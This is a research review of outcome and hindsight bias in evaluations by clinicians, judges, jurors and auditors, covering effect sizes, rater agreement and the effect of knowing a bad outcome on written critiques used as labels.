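### Cases in which the outcome made little difference

The headache case suggests that reviewers ignore the outcome when the care is plainly excellent, but a smaller British survey had mixed results. In 2019 Banham-Hall and Stevens invited 93 clinicians to score three cases from 1 to 5 for an imaginary hospital review meeting. In one version of each case the patient recovered fully, and in the other the patient died shortly after going home. Clinicians scored the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died the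 next day (P < 0.00001). In the survey's own headache case, they scored the care as adequate after recovery and poor after death (P = 0.0003). The survey found no effect of outcome in a chest pain case. The emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's reprinted the abstract and assessed the study in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* (2019).

In Britain, the outcome affected judgments of the headache case but not the chest pain case, the reverse of the Dutch result. The stories and the care differed between the studies, and the contrast suggests that the kind of complaint doesn't determine whether the effect appears. St Emlyn's also points out that the survey was small, seems to have recruited opportunistically at a single institution, and always presented the cases in the same order. Scores in all three cases ranged from very poor to excellent, so reviewers disagreed widely about what good care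 looks like, even apart from any effect of the outcome.

The strongest counterexample comes from a malpractice study by a University of Iowa team, led by Arthur Hartz, that set out to find whether courts could survey ordinary physicians instead of relying on hired experts. According to Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases*, the team wrote one-page summaries of three closed claims, three variations on two of those claims, and one active claim. In each, a doctor had missed a diagnosis or failed to refer the patient to a specialist. Among community physicians, 219 of 350 family doctors and 110 of 216 specialists replied. For the three closed claims, 47%, 78% and 88% of the family doctors said they would have made a different referral decision from the doctor who was sued.

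Changing the patient's outcome barely affected these referral judgments. The team's later paper, *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care in Alleged Cases* (Graber, Hartz and colleagues, 2005), adds that the outcome also affected ratings of the care much less than the defendant's management did. Relias Media illustrates the point with two cases. In one, a patient died of a heart attack after unusual symptoms, and most physicians thought the doctor had acted adequately. In the other, a young woman survived a late diagnosis of appendicitis, and 80% thought the care inadequate. Because the care differed between the cases, they show that physicians don't judge only by the outcome, but they can't show that the outcome had no influence.

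The effect may have been weak partly because of how the question was worded. Asking physicians whether they would have referred the patient makes them think about their own practice, which may draw their attention away from the outcome, but the Iowa researchers did not compare this wording with another. The groups were also small, with 219 family doctors spread over seven versions, or about 31 per version. A comparison between two groups of that size could easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points. The result is evidence against an effect as large as the one in the Dutch abdominal case, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

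Graber and colleagues then surveyed physicians about an ongoing lawsuit, this time without telling them the outcome. A 35-year-old woman had entered hospital with severe abdominal pain and died of a perforated ulcer. The summary stopped a few hours before her death. Of 18 community physicians, 16 judged the care below standard, as did all 16 academic physicians. Every community physician would have asked for both a CT scan and a surgeon's opinion on admission, and the defendant had ordered neither. The result suggests that physicians can recognise bad care without being told of a death, although these physicians could probably guess at one because the invitation mentioned the malpractice system and the summary described her getting steadily worse.

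### Does experience help?

Ordinary clinical experience seems to make little difference to outcome bias. About two thirds of the Dutch participants had practised for ten years or more, and Plaum and colleagues found that neither years of experience nor specialty affected the ratings. They report that Gupta and colleagues also found no effect of experience. In the British survey, senior doctors were as susceptible as junior ones. Aiyer and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that seniority weakens outcome bias, but these three surveys do not support it. None of them was designed mainly to test seniority, so a small benefit could still exist.

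Nobody seems to have pooled the physician experiments in a meta-analysis, but converting the Dutch percentages into Cohen's d with the standard formula for odds ratios allows a rough comparison with lay people. The gap between good and bad outcomes was about 1.2 for abdominal pain, 1.1 for trauma and 1.0 for chest pain, similar to the d of 1.10 among lay readers of the bypass case in the large replication. The headache case showed no effect, however, and the two groups judged different cases and answered different questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that physicians are as biased as lay people.

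Expertise in investigating accidents might help more than clinical experience does. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, recruited 212 people through the social network X: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety. Everyone read about three hospital incidents (a fall, a problem with an X-ray and a wrong dose) and the findings of an investigation into each. One incident ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death, and the researchers varied which incident had which outcome.

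Ratings of how responsible the staff were rose from 2.99 out of 5 after little or no harm to 3.25 after a death, a small but statistically significant shift. Ratings of how important it was to investigate rose more, from 4.09 to 4.73. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was did not depend on the harm and averaged close to 4 throughout. That doesn't rule out hindsight bias, because every rater knew that an incident had occurred.

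Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias without eliminating it, but their published averages better support the claim that experts are more lenient overall. Experts held staff less responsible, with average ratings of 2.82 for those with a clinical background and 2.66 for the others, against 3.39 among healthcare staff and 3.67 among the public. But a reviewer can be lenient in general and still be swayed by a death. The share of experts who recommended something punitive rose about 10 points, from 14.6% after little or no harm to 24.4% after a death. It rose about 9 points among the public, from 25% to 34%, and from 12.7% to 25.4% among healthcare staff. The experts were less punitive than the public at every level of harm, but the level of harm affected their recommendations about as much. There were only 41 experts, so their rise amounts to four more people and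 is weak evidence in either direction.

Teachers of medicine also show outcome bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands gave lower scores and more negative written feedback when a case ended badly, even though the trainee's diagnostic decision and all other details were the same.

### What short written cases leave out

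A real medical record can run to hundreds of pages, but the physicians in these experiments read a short summary. Plaum and colleagues think this makes their estimates of the bias too low, because a reviewer with a full record can look for signs that foretold the bad result, such as an odd heart tracing that would have meant little at the time. This is plausible and fits the finding that obstetricians saw more oxygen shortage in the same tracing when told of a bad outcome. But a fuller record also gives the reviewer more evidence besides the outcome. Gupta and colleagues found the smallest effects where the quality of care was clear, so if extra detail makes the quality clearer, the bias in real reviews could be smaller. No experiment described here tested this directly by varying the length of the record.

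The people who answer surveys may not resemble the people who conduct reviews. The Dutch team invited all 767 emergency physicians in the country and around 100 general practitioners, and 191 took part. Only one of them had ever served as an expert for a medical disciplinary committee, so the survey could not show whether that kind of practice protects a reviewer from bias. The participants also had nothing at stake, whereas a real reviewer may know the doctor, fear a lawsuit or have to face the family.

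Real reviewers often work in groups, which Lea and colleagues suggest could reduce or increase bias. One reviewer might correct the others by pointing out that the scan looked normal at the time, or reviewers who all know about the death might convince one another that the problem was obvious. They add that even when an investigation names a team, one person has probably done most of the analysis.

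## Experiments with auditors and with those who judge them

An auditor decides whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances, and whether to warn readers that the company may not survive the coming year. If the auditor gives no warning and the company later goes bankrupt or a fraud is discovered, investors often sue, and the people who judge the audit already know what happened.

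The German payments company Wirecard filed for bankruptcy in June 2020 after allegations of a €3.2 billion accounting fraud. A European regulator criticised the German bodies responsible for policing its accounts for reacting too slowly, and one of them replied that hindsight bias had distorted the findings. Bigus and Georgiou describe the case in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* and list press reports from 2015 onwards that questioned Wirecard's accounts. The claim of hindsight bias is hard to assess without knowing how many sound companies had attracted similar reports.

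### Court judges

A judge can rate an auditor harshly for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The public tends to expect more from an audit than auditors think they owe, a difference accountants call the expectation gap. Suppose a judge who knows about a bankruptcy gives the audit 3 out of 7, while an auditor who doesn't know about it gives the same audit 5. The two-point difference could come from the expectation gap, from knowing about the bankruptcy, or from both.

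In 1993 Anderson, Lowe and Reckers separated the expectation gap from the effect of knowing the outcome by testing 65 American judges and 58 auditors from one of the largest accounting firms. The judges rated the auditor's decisions lower than the auditors did, which reflects the expectation gap. Duh and Lin (2010) report in *Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges' Evaluation of Audit Quality* that knowing the outcome also affected the ratings within each profession, so the auditors' familiarity with audit work did not prevent the effect.

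Duh and Lin ran an experiment in Taiwan, where professional judges decide cases without a jury. Their 42 judges read about a maker of electronic toys that faced a possible strike, a tougher American safety law and a major customer short of cash. The auditors had considered all this and given the company a clean report, with no warning about its survival. Half the judges rated the audit at that point. The other half first read that the customer had gone bankrupt, the union had voted to strike, the law had passed and the toy maker had collapsed. These judges rated the audit 2.91 out of 7 on average, against 3.74 from those who learned no outcome (a d of about 0.64). With so few judges, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice that size.

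The version with the bankruptcy also mentioned that investors were suing the auditors for issuing the wrong report. Some of the drop may be a response to that accusation, although in real cases bankruptcies and such lawsuits usually occur together. The experiment also had no Bayesian benchmark, so it cannot show whether the judges reacted too strongly or too weakly, as in reverse outcome bias.

Duh and Lin conclude that experience protects judges from the effect. Among judges with less than about eight and a half years of experience, news of the bankruptcy lowered the average rating from 4.36 to 2.90. Among more experienced judges, it lowered the average only from 3.05 to 2.91, which was not significant. But both groups gave practically the same rating when they knew of the bankruptcy. The experienced judges' ratings fell less because they were already harsh without that knowledge.

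Long service may teach judges to rely only on the file. Or experienced judges may have assumed a bad outcome that nobody had mentioned, because they have learned that audits reach a court only after something has gone wrong. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and each average rests on only 10 or 11 judges. It is still the clearest hint so far that experience might matter, since years of practice made no difference among physicians.

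### Jurors

Jurors have no such experience. Bigus and Georgiou cite evidence that jurors are more prone to hindsight bias than judges, although judges show it too. Duh and Lin describe two American experiments in which jurors judged auditors. In one, a 2001 study by Kadous, 216 jurors assessed an auditor's legal liability, and those who learned that the accounts had been wrong thought the auditor more liable. The jurors also thought the auditor more liable for failing to consult an expert, so they considered conduct as well as the result.

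In the other experiment, Lowe and Reckers (1994) gave 92 jurors the case on which Duh and Lin modelled their Taiwanese one. Some jurors learned only that the company had gone bankrupt, while others also had to consider how it might have survived. Those who considered other outcomes thought the auditor's report more appropriate than the rest did. The jurors' first reaction to the bankruptcy could therefore be changed.

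### Auditors reviewing auditors

Auditors review one another's work within and between firms. In *Does Identification with the Firm and Profession Mitigate Outcome Effect on Auditors'* (Johnson-Snyder and Killingsworth, 2020), 63 American audit managers, partners and firm owners reviewed another partner's decision. The partner had accepted a client's forecast of 6% annual growth from a new line of sporting goods. Slower growth might have required the client to write down goodwill, an asset that records the premium paid for an acquired business. The reviewers read a memo and five working papers, learned whether sales had met the forecast, and rated their agreement with the partner from 1 to 7.

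The outcome shifted agreement by about two thirds of a point (d ≈ 0.43) after adjusting for the reviewers' attitudes to their firm and profession. Johnson-Snyder and Killingsworth call this significant at p = 0.05, but they used a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.09. They also dropped 19 of the 82 people who finished the survey for failing checks on what they had read. They claim that loyalty to the firm changes the effect, but the abstract reports a smaller effect among loyal auditors and the results section reports a larger one. The tests behind this claim only compare how loyal the two outcome groups were, so they cannot show whether loyalty changes the effect.

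### Which facts seem relevant afterwards

Fischhoff's students rated a sentence as more relevant when it fitted the ending they had read. Kim Anderson (2014), in *The Effects Of Hindsight Bias On Experienced And Inexperienced Auditors' Relevance Ratings*, looked for the same pattern among 114 auditors from large international firms. The auditors studied the accounts of a troubled chemical manufacturer and then opened a sealed envelope. A third of them read that the company had gone bankrupt the following year, another third read that it had survived, and the rest were given no outcome. Anderson told the auditors to ignore the outcome and estimate the chance of survival as it stood at the end of the audit.

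| Envelope | Estimated chance of survival | Relevance of adverse factors (0–6) | Relevance of mitigating factors (0–6) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome | 60.7% | 4.30 | 3.67 | 0.63 |
| Bankruptcy | 54.4% | 4.44 | 3.39 | 1.05 |
| Survival | 67.0% | 4.28 | 3.63 | 0.65 |

Each outcome moved the estimate by about 6 points in its own direction, a shift just short of significance. The full gap of 12.6 points between bankruptcy and survival is clear, with a d of about 0.72, but it may not be an error. The auditors who learned no outcome disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points. By the formula for the justified rise (v/m), an auditor with that much uncertainty could raise the estimated chance of bankruptcy by 7.6 points on learning that it had occurred, which is more than the observed rise of 6.3.

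The effect on relevance was weaker. Adverse factors included a likely lawsuit and the possible loss of a major customer, while mitigating factors included competitive technology and steady credit from suppliers. All groups considered the adverse factors more relevant than the mitigating ones. News of the bankruptcy widened the gap from 0.63 to 1.05, mostly because participants considered the mitigating factors less relevant. The increase was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.047) but not in a two-sided one, and the comparison across all three groups was not significant (p = 0.169). News that the company had survived had almost no effect, and experienced auditors showed no larger effect than beginners.

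Anderson attributes the lack of a shift after survival to how auditors work. Auditors can be sued for failing to warn of a bankruptcy, but an unnecessary warning loses them a client at most. Professional standards also direct them to look for adverse factors first. If this explanation is right, training can limit how much a good outcome influences what seems relevant, but it does so by giving bad signs more weight in every case.

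### Compared with physicians

Outcomes seem to affect verdicts on audits somewhat less than verdicts on medical care, but the samples are too small to be sure. The physician figures below are converted from Plaum and colleagues' percentages and exclude the headache case.

| Who judged | Outcomes compared | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch physicians, three cases | good and bad | 1.0 to 1.2 | |
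| Audit managers and partners | good and bad | 0.43 | −0.07 to 0.93 |
| Dutch physicians, three cases | none and bad | 0.3 to 1.0 | |
| Taiwanese judges | none and bad | 0.64 | 0.02 to 1.26 |

The effects on probability estimates look more alike. Estimates in Anderson's bankruptcy and survival groups differed by 12.6 points, close to the 12-point difference between good and bad outcomes in two of the Dutch medical cases, though the third showed 24. Auditors and physicians may revise their view of the risk by similar amounts but differ in how much the outcome affects their verdicts. This is only a possibility, because each study used different cases and questions.

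### Suspicions that come to nothing

Most reviews of an auditor's work are performance ratings by a superior, unrelated to any lawsuit, and the outcome is often whether the auditor found anything. Auditing standards require professional skepticism, meaning a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the evidence. An auditor who notices a red flag, a sign that the accounts may be wrong, should follow it up. This takes time and can annoy the client, and the explanation is usually innocent.

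In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) tested how superiors judge a staff auditor's extra investigative work. They kept the staff auditor's reasoning and actions the same and varied only whether the investigation found a misstatement (an error or false figure in the accounts). Superiors gave lower ratings when it found none. In *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, Schaefer and Brazel add that this happened even when the staff auditor had kept the superior informed, and even when the superior had approved the extra work.

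The approval weakens the most obvious defence of these ratings. A superior who hears only that an investigation found nothing might reasonably suspect that the red flag was flimsy, but one who agreed beforehand that it deserved investigation has less reason to. Still, a rating of performance can properly include results, and finding a misstatement has real value for the firm and may also show skill in the search. *The outcome effect (2013)*, a review of accounting research, considers several views on how far outcome effects are undesirable biases.

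A 2018 replication again found higher ratings for auditors who had identified a misstatement, and FORRT's atlas lists it as successful. Brazel also led this study, so it was not an independent check. An attempt in the study to reduce the effect failed. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer use the term "costly skepticism" for appropriate skepticism that takes time or loses goodwill and finds no misstatement. They write that in the two earlier studies, superiors did not reward it even when the auditor had recorded why the work went over budget.

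Skeptical auditors often investigate and find no misstatement, because serious misstatements are rare. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* cites an examination of 160 samples from 51 audits, in which nearly 60% of the samples contained no misstatement. Firms also combine each auditor's ratings and rank them against colleagues' to decide raises and promotions, so a slightly lower rating can mean losing a raise or promotion. Auditors who care about their ratings may therefore learn to investigate less.

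### Reward for finding or penalty for not finding

How strong this incentive is depends on a point that a comparison of two outcomes cannot settle. Superiors may reward auditors who find something, penalise those who don't, or do both. Suppose that, compared with letting the matter drop, finding a misstatement adds r to an auditor's rating and finding nothing subtracts c. If a suspicion proves correct with probability q, investigating raises the expected rating only when

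q × r > (1 − q) × c

If one suspicion in ten proves correct, the reward has to be more than nine times the penalty. If there is no penalty, any reward that outweighs the effort is enough.

Marshall, Mullis and colleagues separated these possibilities in two experiments with practising auditors by independently varying the skeptical action, its result and the budget overrun. They also found higher ratings for auditors who identified a misstatement. But they concluded that superiors were rewarding success, not punishing failure, and that auditors who found nothing were not rated lower for going over budget. These findings support the outcome effect but challenge the claim that it discourages skepticism.

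Evidence from outside auditing suggests that superiors do punish bad results. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' assessments of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Narrow results depend a good deal on luck, so players should have performed about equally well in both cases. Yet coaches rated them sharply lower after a loss, and player turnover tripled. The bias was stronger where the objective measures of performance were less complete. But a lost match is a more visible failure than a suspicion that proved unfounded, so the football evidence doesn't refute Marshall and colleagues.

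Auditors' beliefs about their superiors also matter, whether or not they are right. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this with 112 audit seniors, who imagined working for a superior they did not know. All had already followed up a suspicion that came to nothing. Half then received a good evaluation for it and half a middling one. They then examined the client's sales, which were growing although other figures, such as the number of customers, were falling. The size of the fall varied, and the seniors had to decide whether to investigate further.

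The reward tended to backfire. Seniors who received it saw it as luck that was unlikely to recur, which made them less inclined to investigate. They noticed that the more severe red flags contradicted the client's account, but they were no more likely to act on them and less willing to tell their manager. The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because it relies on a statistical link between how the seniors saw the reward and what they did next. The finding is consistent with a workplace where people expect no credit for a fruitless investigation, whether or not their superiors would give it.

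Consistent rewards worked better. The published version of the paper reports that when a superior regularly rewarded costly skepticism, auditors became less risk-averse and more skeptical. In a university news release, Shipman (2021) quotes Brazel's warning that without support "the workplace essentially trains them to avoid investigating potential problems".

Some superiors already give such rewards. NC State's *How to Build a Team of 'Appropriately Skeptical' Financial Statement Auditors* describes a survey in which 127 audit supervisors rated a junior auditor who had properly pursued a red flag that turned out to have an innocent explanation. Supervisors gave higher ratings if they tended to suspend judgment, had been rewarded for skepticism themselves, or had worked where junior and senior staff consulted one another. The researchers looked at 19 possible influences, so one of these links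 could easily be due to chance. The survey also cannot show that any of these factors makes supervisors fairer.

### Too little work or too much

Bigus and Georgiou predict the opposite problem, that hindsight bias in court makes auditors work too hard. In their model, an auditor chooses how much to spend on an audit, written here as x thousand dollars. If the client's project is bad, the auditor misses the problem with probability 1/(1 + x) and the investors lose their money. Let L be that possible loss, also in thousands, multiplied by the probability that the project is bad. The best audit minimises its own cost plus the expected loss:

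x + L/(1 + x), which is smallest at x* = √L − 1

If investors stand to lose $1 million and the project has a 10% chance of being bad, L is 100 and the auditor should spend $9,000, which leaves an expected loss of $10,000. An unbiased court would hold the auditor liable only for spending less than $9,000.

A judge with hindsight bias gives the auditor credit for less work than the file shows. If the judge overlooks $3,000 worth of that work, the auditor has to spend $12,000 to look careful. That costs less than spending $9,000 and facing $10,000 in expected damages, so the auditor does the extra work. The extra $3,000 prevents only about $2,300 in expected losses, and investors pay for it through a higher audit fee.

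When the judge overlooks more than √L, or $10,000 in this example, looking careful becomes too expensive, so the auditor goes back to spending $9,000 and accepts the risk of damages. Bigus and Georgiou therefore warn that training judges to resist hindsight could backfire by reducing a strong bias to a mild one. But √L is always greater than x*, so the judge would have to overlook more work than a proper audit contains. This seems unlikely, so excessive effort is the model's more plausible prediction. The model is theoretical, and Bigus and Georgiou suggest experiments to test it. It also assumes that auditors know how biased the judge will be.

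Whether auditors do too little or too much work should depend on whose judgment they fear. A junior auditor working for an unfamiliar superior on an apparently healthy client has most to fear from going over budget and finding nothing. Investigating less avoids that, at least if the superior penalises fruitless work or the auditor thinks so. A partner deciding how much work to do on a visibly troubled client has more to fear from a bankruptcy and a lawsuit, in which a record of extra work would be a defence. Anderson's auditors gave adverse factors more weight even when they knew the company had survived, so they seem to have been more concerned about bankruptcy and lawsuits.

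Both problems can occur in the same audit. A firm worried about lawsuits may demand more documented checks, while a junior auditor short of time ignores an odd figure that none of the checks covers. Schaefer and Brazel describe a survey by Westermann and colleagues that is consistent with this. Auditors reported that inspections and reviews of their working papers made them more skeptical, while tight time budgets and excessive documentation made them less so.

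## What knowing the outcome changes in a written critique

In most of the experiments described so far, participants gave a rating. A written critique also shows which errors the reviewer marked, how many, and for what reasons, and AI developers use that information too. The few studies that looked at reviewers' comments suggest that knowing about a death or a bankruptcy changes the comments as well, though in principle it could lower only the score.

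### Supervisors' comments on trainees

The fullest evidence comes from a study in which Dutch supervisors of trainee general practitioners were harsher when a case ended badly. For *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen and colleagues recruited 62 supervisors at a training seminar in Rotterdam in June 2023, without telling them the study's purpose. The supervisors averaged almost 20 years of experience as doctors. Each read six invented cases in which the symptoms fitted two diagnoses. In one, a trainee assumes that a breathless patient has pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics, without considering or testing for a blood clot in the lung. The case is identical up to the ending, in which the patient either recovers or gets worse because there was a clot.

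Each supervisor read three cases with good outcomes and three with bad ones. For each case, they scored the trainee from 1 to 10, listed weak and strong points, and then scored the trainee again. Van Sassen and colleagues split the comments into single ideas and counted them.

| Average per case | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 5.25 | 6.26 |
| Negative points | 2.35 | 1.80 |
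| Positive points | 2.28 | 2.31 |

The gap in scores has a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 points. The pass mark in Dutch education is 6, so the average score was a fail after a bad outcome and a pass after a good one. Critiques written after a bad outcome also contained 31% more criticisms, or about one extra for every two critiques. The amount of praise did not differ, though this may be because the form asked for strengths as well as weaknesses. A reviewer writing without such a form might leave out the praise.

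Writing down their reasons did not correct the supervisors' scores. The second round of scores was practically the same as the first, and the gap between scores for good and bad outcomes was just as wide. Perhaps the supervisors remembered their first number, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did. Since they scored before they commented, some of the comments may also be justifications for a number they had already chosen. The study did not test whether marking the errors before scoring would change the result.

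The study also lacked a group that wasn't told the outcome, so some or all of the gap may come from supervisors holding back criticism after a recovery.

### Why a search of the text would miss the bias

The supervisors hardly ever wrote about the outcome itself, with comments such as "the patient nearly died because of this". About 97% of their points concerned the process, meaning what the trainee did or failed to do. This share was slightly higher after a bad outcome (98%) than after a good one (96%).

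These percentages imply roughly one point about the outcome for every eleven critiques of cases with bad endings, and one for every six critiques of cases with good endings. If a developer discarded every critique that mentioned the outcome, they would keep most of the harsher critiques and lose a larger share of the lenient ones. Deleting only the sentences that mention the outcome would be no better, because the other criticisms and the score would stay.

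Supervisors gave details of what went wrong in 88% of their negative points and of what went right in 44% of their positive ones. The outcome did not significantly change either share. They softened about half of their negative feedback with polite phrases such as "could have" or "I think", regardless of the outcome. So a critique written after a bad outcome contains more criticism but otherwise looks like any other careful critique.

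The 97% figure needs careful interpretation because the coders counted any comment that didn't refer to the outcome as process-related. The category could therefore include vague remarks as well as close analysis of the trainee's reasoning. The coders also agreed only moderately on which comments were about the outcome. People in other settings may be more open about the outcome's influence. In the large replication of the bypass case, about one in six lay readers gave the outcome as a reason for their rating, though a search for mentions of the outcome would still have missed most of the readers.

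### Invented errors and selectively noticed errors

The extra criticism in the Dutch study may well have been correct. In both versions of each case, the trainee failed to consider or test for the other diagnosis, and van Sassen and colleagues treat this as a real error whether or not it had consequences. The comment "should have thought of a clot" was right in both versions, but supervisors may have been more likely to write it when there was a clot.

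Knowing the outcome can distort a critique in two ways. A reviewer may mark something as an error even though it was sound given what the decision maker knew, or may mark a real flaw after a failure but overlook the same flaw after a success. Someone who checks the critique against the file can catch the first distortion, but the second is much harder to catch because every flaw the reviewer marked is real.

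Suppose that 100 decisions contain the same omission and half of them end badly. Reviewers mark the omission in 40 of the 50 failures and 20 of the 50 successes. All 60 marks are correct, so checking them would reveal no errors. The errors are in the 40 unmarked decisions, 30 of which ended well. Anyone who relies on the marks alone will conclude that the omission was twice as common in the failures. Removing marks from the failures would make the reviews less accurate, and the right correction would be to mark the omission in more of the successes.

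Van Sassen and colleagues partly defend the extra criticism. They argue that withholding the outcome until a supervisor has given feedback would be undesirable in everyday practice, because knowing it leads to more of the specific comments that trainees can learn from. This is reasonable for teaching, since a trainee benefits from hearing about a real omission at any time, but weaker for labels that will be used to compare decisions. The argument also rests on a comparison between bad and good outcomes, which cannot show that supervisors would write fewer useful comments if they didn't know the outcome.

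Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms (2016) measured outcome bias and hindsight bias together in *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*. They asked 12 radiologists to look for nodules (small growths) in 40 chest images, half of which were abnormal. For the first reading, the radiologists knew only that the patients had been coughing for at least three weeks. Two weeks later they read the same images again without realising it. This time they were told that the images had originally been reported as normal, that every patient had a lung tumour six months later, and which lobe of the lung it was in. The second reading put them in a position similar to that of an expert witness in a malpractice case.

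In the second reading, with a lobe named, the radiologists located 45% of the real nodules, up from 35% in the first. They also put more false marks in that lobe. On images with no nodule, the average radiologist made 7.8 such marks, up from 4.2. In a written critique, the extra correct marks correspond to real errors that a reviewer notices only after learning of the harm, and the extra false marks correspond to errors that never happened. An expert witness who made either kind of mark could sincerely testify that the tumour had been visible all along.

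Littlefair and colleagues named the lobe, which told their radiologists where to look as well as what the outcome was. False marks in the other lobes fell by more than two thirds. A reviewer who knows only that the patient later developed cancer would have less to go on. Someone who reviews the log of a failed computer program and can see which test it failed may be closer to the radiologists' position. All the radiologists read the images in the same order, so practice might account for some of the change.

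### Labels for faulty reasoning

In the Dutch cases, anyone can check whether the trainee considered a clot. Many error annotations also include the type of mistake, which requires a guess about someone's thinking. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to make this judgment for eight diagnostic cases by choosing from a list of cognitive biases. These are systematic errors of thinking, such as settling on the first diagnosis that seems to fit. The ending implied that the diagnosis was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

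The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. The increase held across individual biases, which they reported 73% to 125% more often after a wrong diagnosis. They should have been good at the task, since the researchers recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, according to Sherbino and Frank in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*. (Sherbino worked on the study, though Frank wrote the summary.) Sherbino and Frank add that only 8% of the physicians saw a diagnostic error when the ending fitted the diagnosis, compared with 60% when it did not.

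That last difference is partly legitimate, because a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong is an error in one ordinary sense. But the claim that a doctor settled on a diagnosis too early is about how the doctor reasoned, and Zwaan and colleagues did not calculate how strongly the outcome should count as evidence for it.

The physicians also disagreed almost completely about which biases were present. Researchers usually measure agreement of this kind with a statistic called kappa. It compares pₒ, the share of judgments on which two reviewers agree, with pₑ, the share on which they would agree by chance:

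κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

As *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains, a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the study, kappa for the individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044.

If two reviewers each tick "settled too early" at random in 20% of cases, they will both tick it in 4% of cases and both leave it blank in 64%. They will agree 68% of the time, but kappa will be zero because this is the agreement expected by chance. When one reviewer has ticked the label, the chance that the other has too is still 20%. With a kappa of 0.044, that chance rises to 23.5%, so knowing that one expert ticked the label barely helps predict whether a second expert would.

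Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives the example of two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was only 0.18, because almost all the answers were "yes". When the researchers rearranged the data to have equal numbers of "yes" and "no", with the same 53 agreements, it rose to 0.77. If the physicians rarely chose most of the biases on the list, their kappas could look worse than they should. But a kappa of zero still means chance agreement, however common the answers are.

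Reviewers who know the same outcome can agree because of it, so their agreement doesn't show that their labels are free of outcome bias. Sherbino and Frank report rates for seeing an error of 8% after a good ending and 60% after a bad one. Suppose that reviewers saw errors at these rates but otherwise answered at random. Over an equal mix of both kinds of case, two such reviewers would reach a kappa of 0.30 without considering the doctors' reasoning. Averaging the answers of more reviewers would cancel out the random disagreements but leave the influence of the outcome, because that pushes everyone in the same direction.

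The lack of agreement also makes it hard to say whether reviewers invented the extra biases or selectively noticed them. If the doctors in the cases had shown particular biases that reviewers spotted only after a failure, the reviewers would probably have agreed on them at least a little. Instead, they seem to have concluded that something must have gone wrong and then disagreed about what it was. This is only one reading, however. The study was small, the cases may have lacked detail, and the medical literature doesn't define the biases clearly, so two physicians may have noticed the same flaw and named it differently.

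### How the outcome changes the reasons

A reviewer's comments could become harsher after a failure because the reviewer remembers more of the damning facts, sees the same facts in a worse light, or gives them more weight. In *Outcome information and the evaluation of auditor performance*, Wermert (2002) tried to separate these explanations by measuring what 71 mock jurors judging an audit recalled of the trial evidence, how they interpreted it and how much weight they gave it. A path analysis, which estimates how much each of these accounts for the link between the outcome and the verdict, suggested that interpretation and weighting explained the link. Recall made no difference to how the jurors evaluated the auditors.

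The role of weighting is consistent with the relevance ratings from Fischhoff's students and, more weakly, with those from Anderson's auditors. If recall plays no part, giving reviewers the complete file and time to reread it won't remove the bias. But a sample of 71 is small for a model with several routes, so the study could have missed a weak effect of recall. The statistics also can't establish whether jurors judged the evidence before they assigned blame. A juror may decide to blame the auditor first and then describe the evidence as damning.

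Knowing the outcome can also change the standard that reviewers apply. In the experiments in *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases* (Kadous, 1996), information about the outcome changed jurors' opinions of how much work an auditor should do *in general* and their estimates of the probability of a loss. Together, these two changes accounted for the outcome's effect on how jurors evaluated the auditor.

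A changed standard would be very hard to spot in a critique, because "The trainee should have tested for a clot" reads as a plain statement about good practice. A supervisor who writes it after the patient deteriorates may sincerely believe that every trainee should test every such patient, but may not have believed it an hour earlier. A changed standard also makes it harder to distinguish invented errors from selectively noticed ones, since whether an omission is an error depends on how much care the reviewer thinks the situation required. The practical test is whether the reviewer would apply the same standard if the patient recovered.

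Researchers in Britain observed doctors' reasons change during a discussion after the doctors learned how a case had ended (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022, *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*). Groups of doctors received the same case, based on a real investigation into a homicide by a psychiatric patient, and first discussed the risks without knowing the outcome. Halfway through, each group learned one of three endings: the patient had died by suicide, had killed someone, or had not been involved in any incident.

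According to the early results, the doctors kept to the treatment plans they had already favoured but changed how they talked about the case. Those who learned of the homicide pointed out passages about risk to others that they had paid less attention to before. Those who learned of the suicide talked about how hard it had been to judge the risk to others and how sensitive they had been to it. Those who learned that nothing had happened thought much better of the original plan for the patient. The doctors also built stories to explain the outcome they had heard, and became less sure of their own plans when that outcome surprised them.

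The full study, *A qualitative study examining mental health clinicians’ risk-related opinions* (2026), included 31 participants in ten groups. Before participants learned the outcome, their predictions and their confidence in them varied widely. Afterwards, there were signs of hindsight bias, and some participants changed their view in light of the outcome. Participants also worried that a serious incident could harm their careers.

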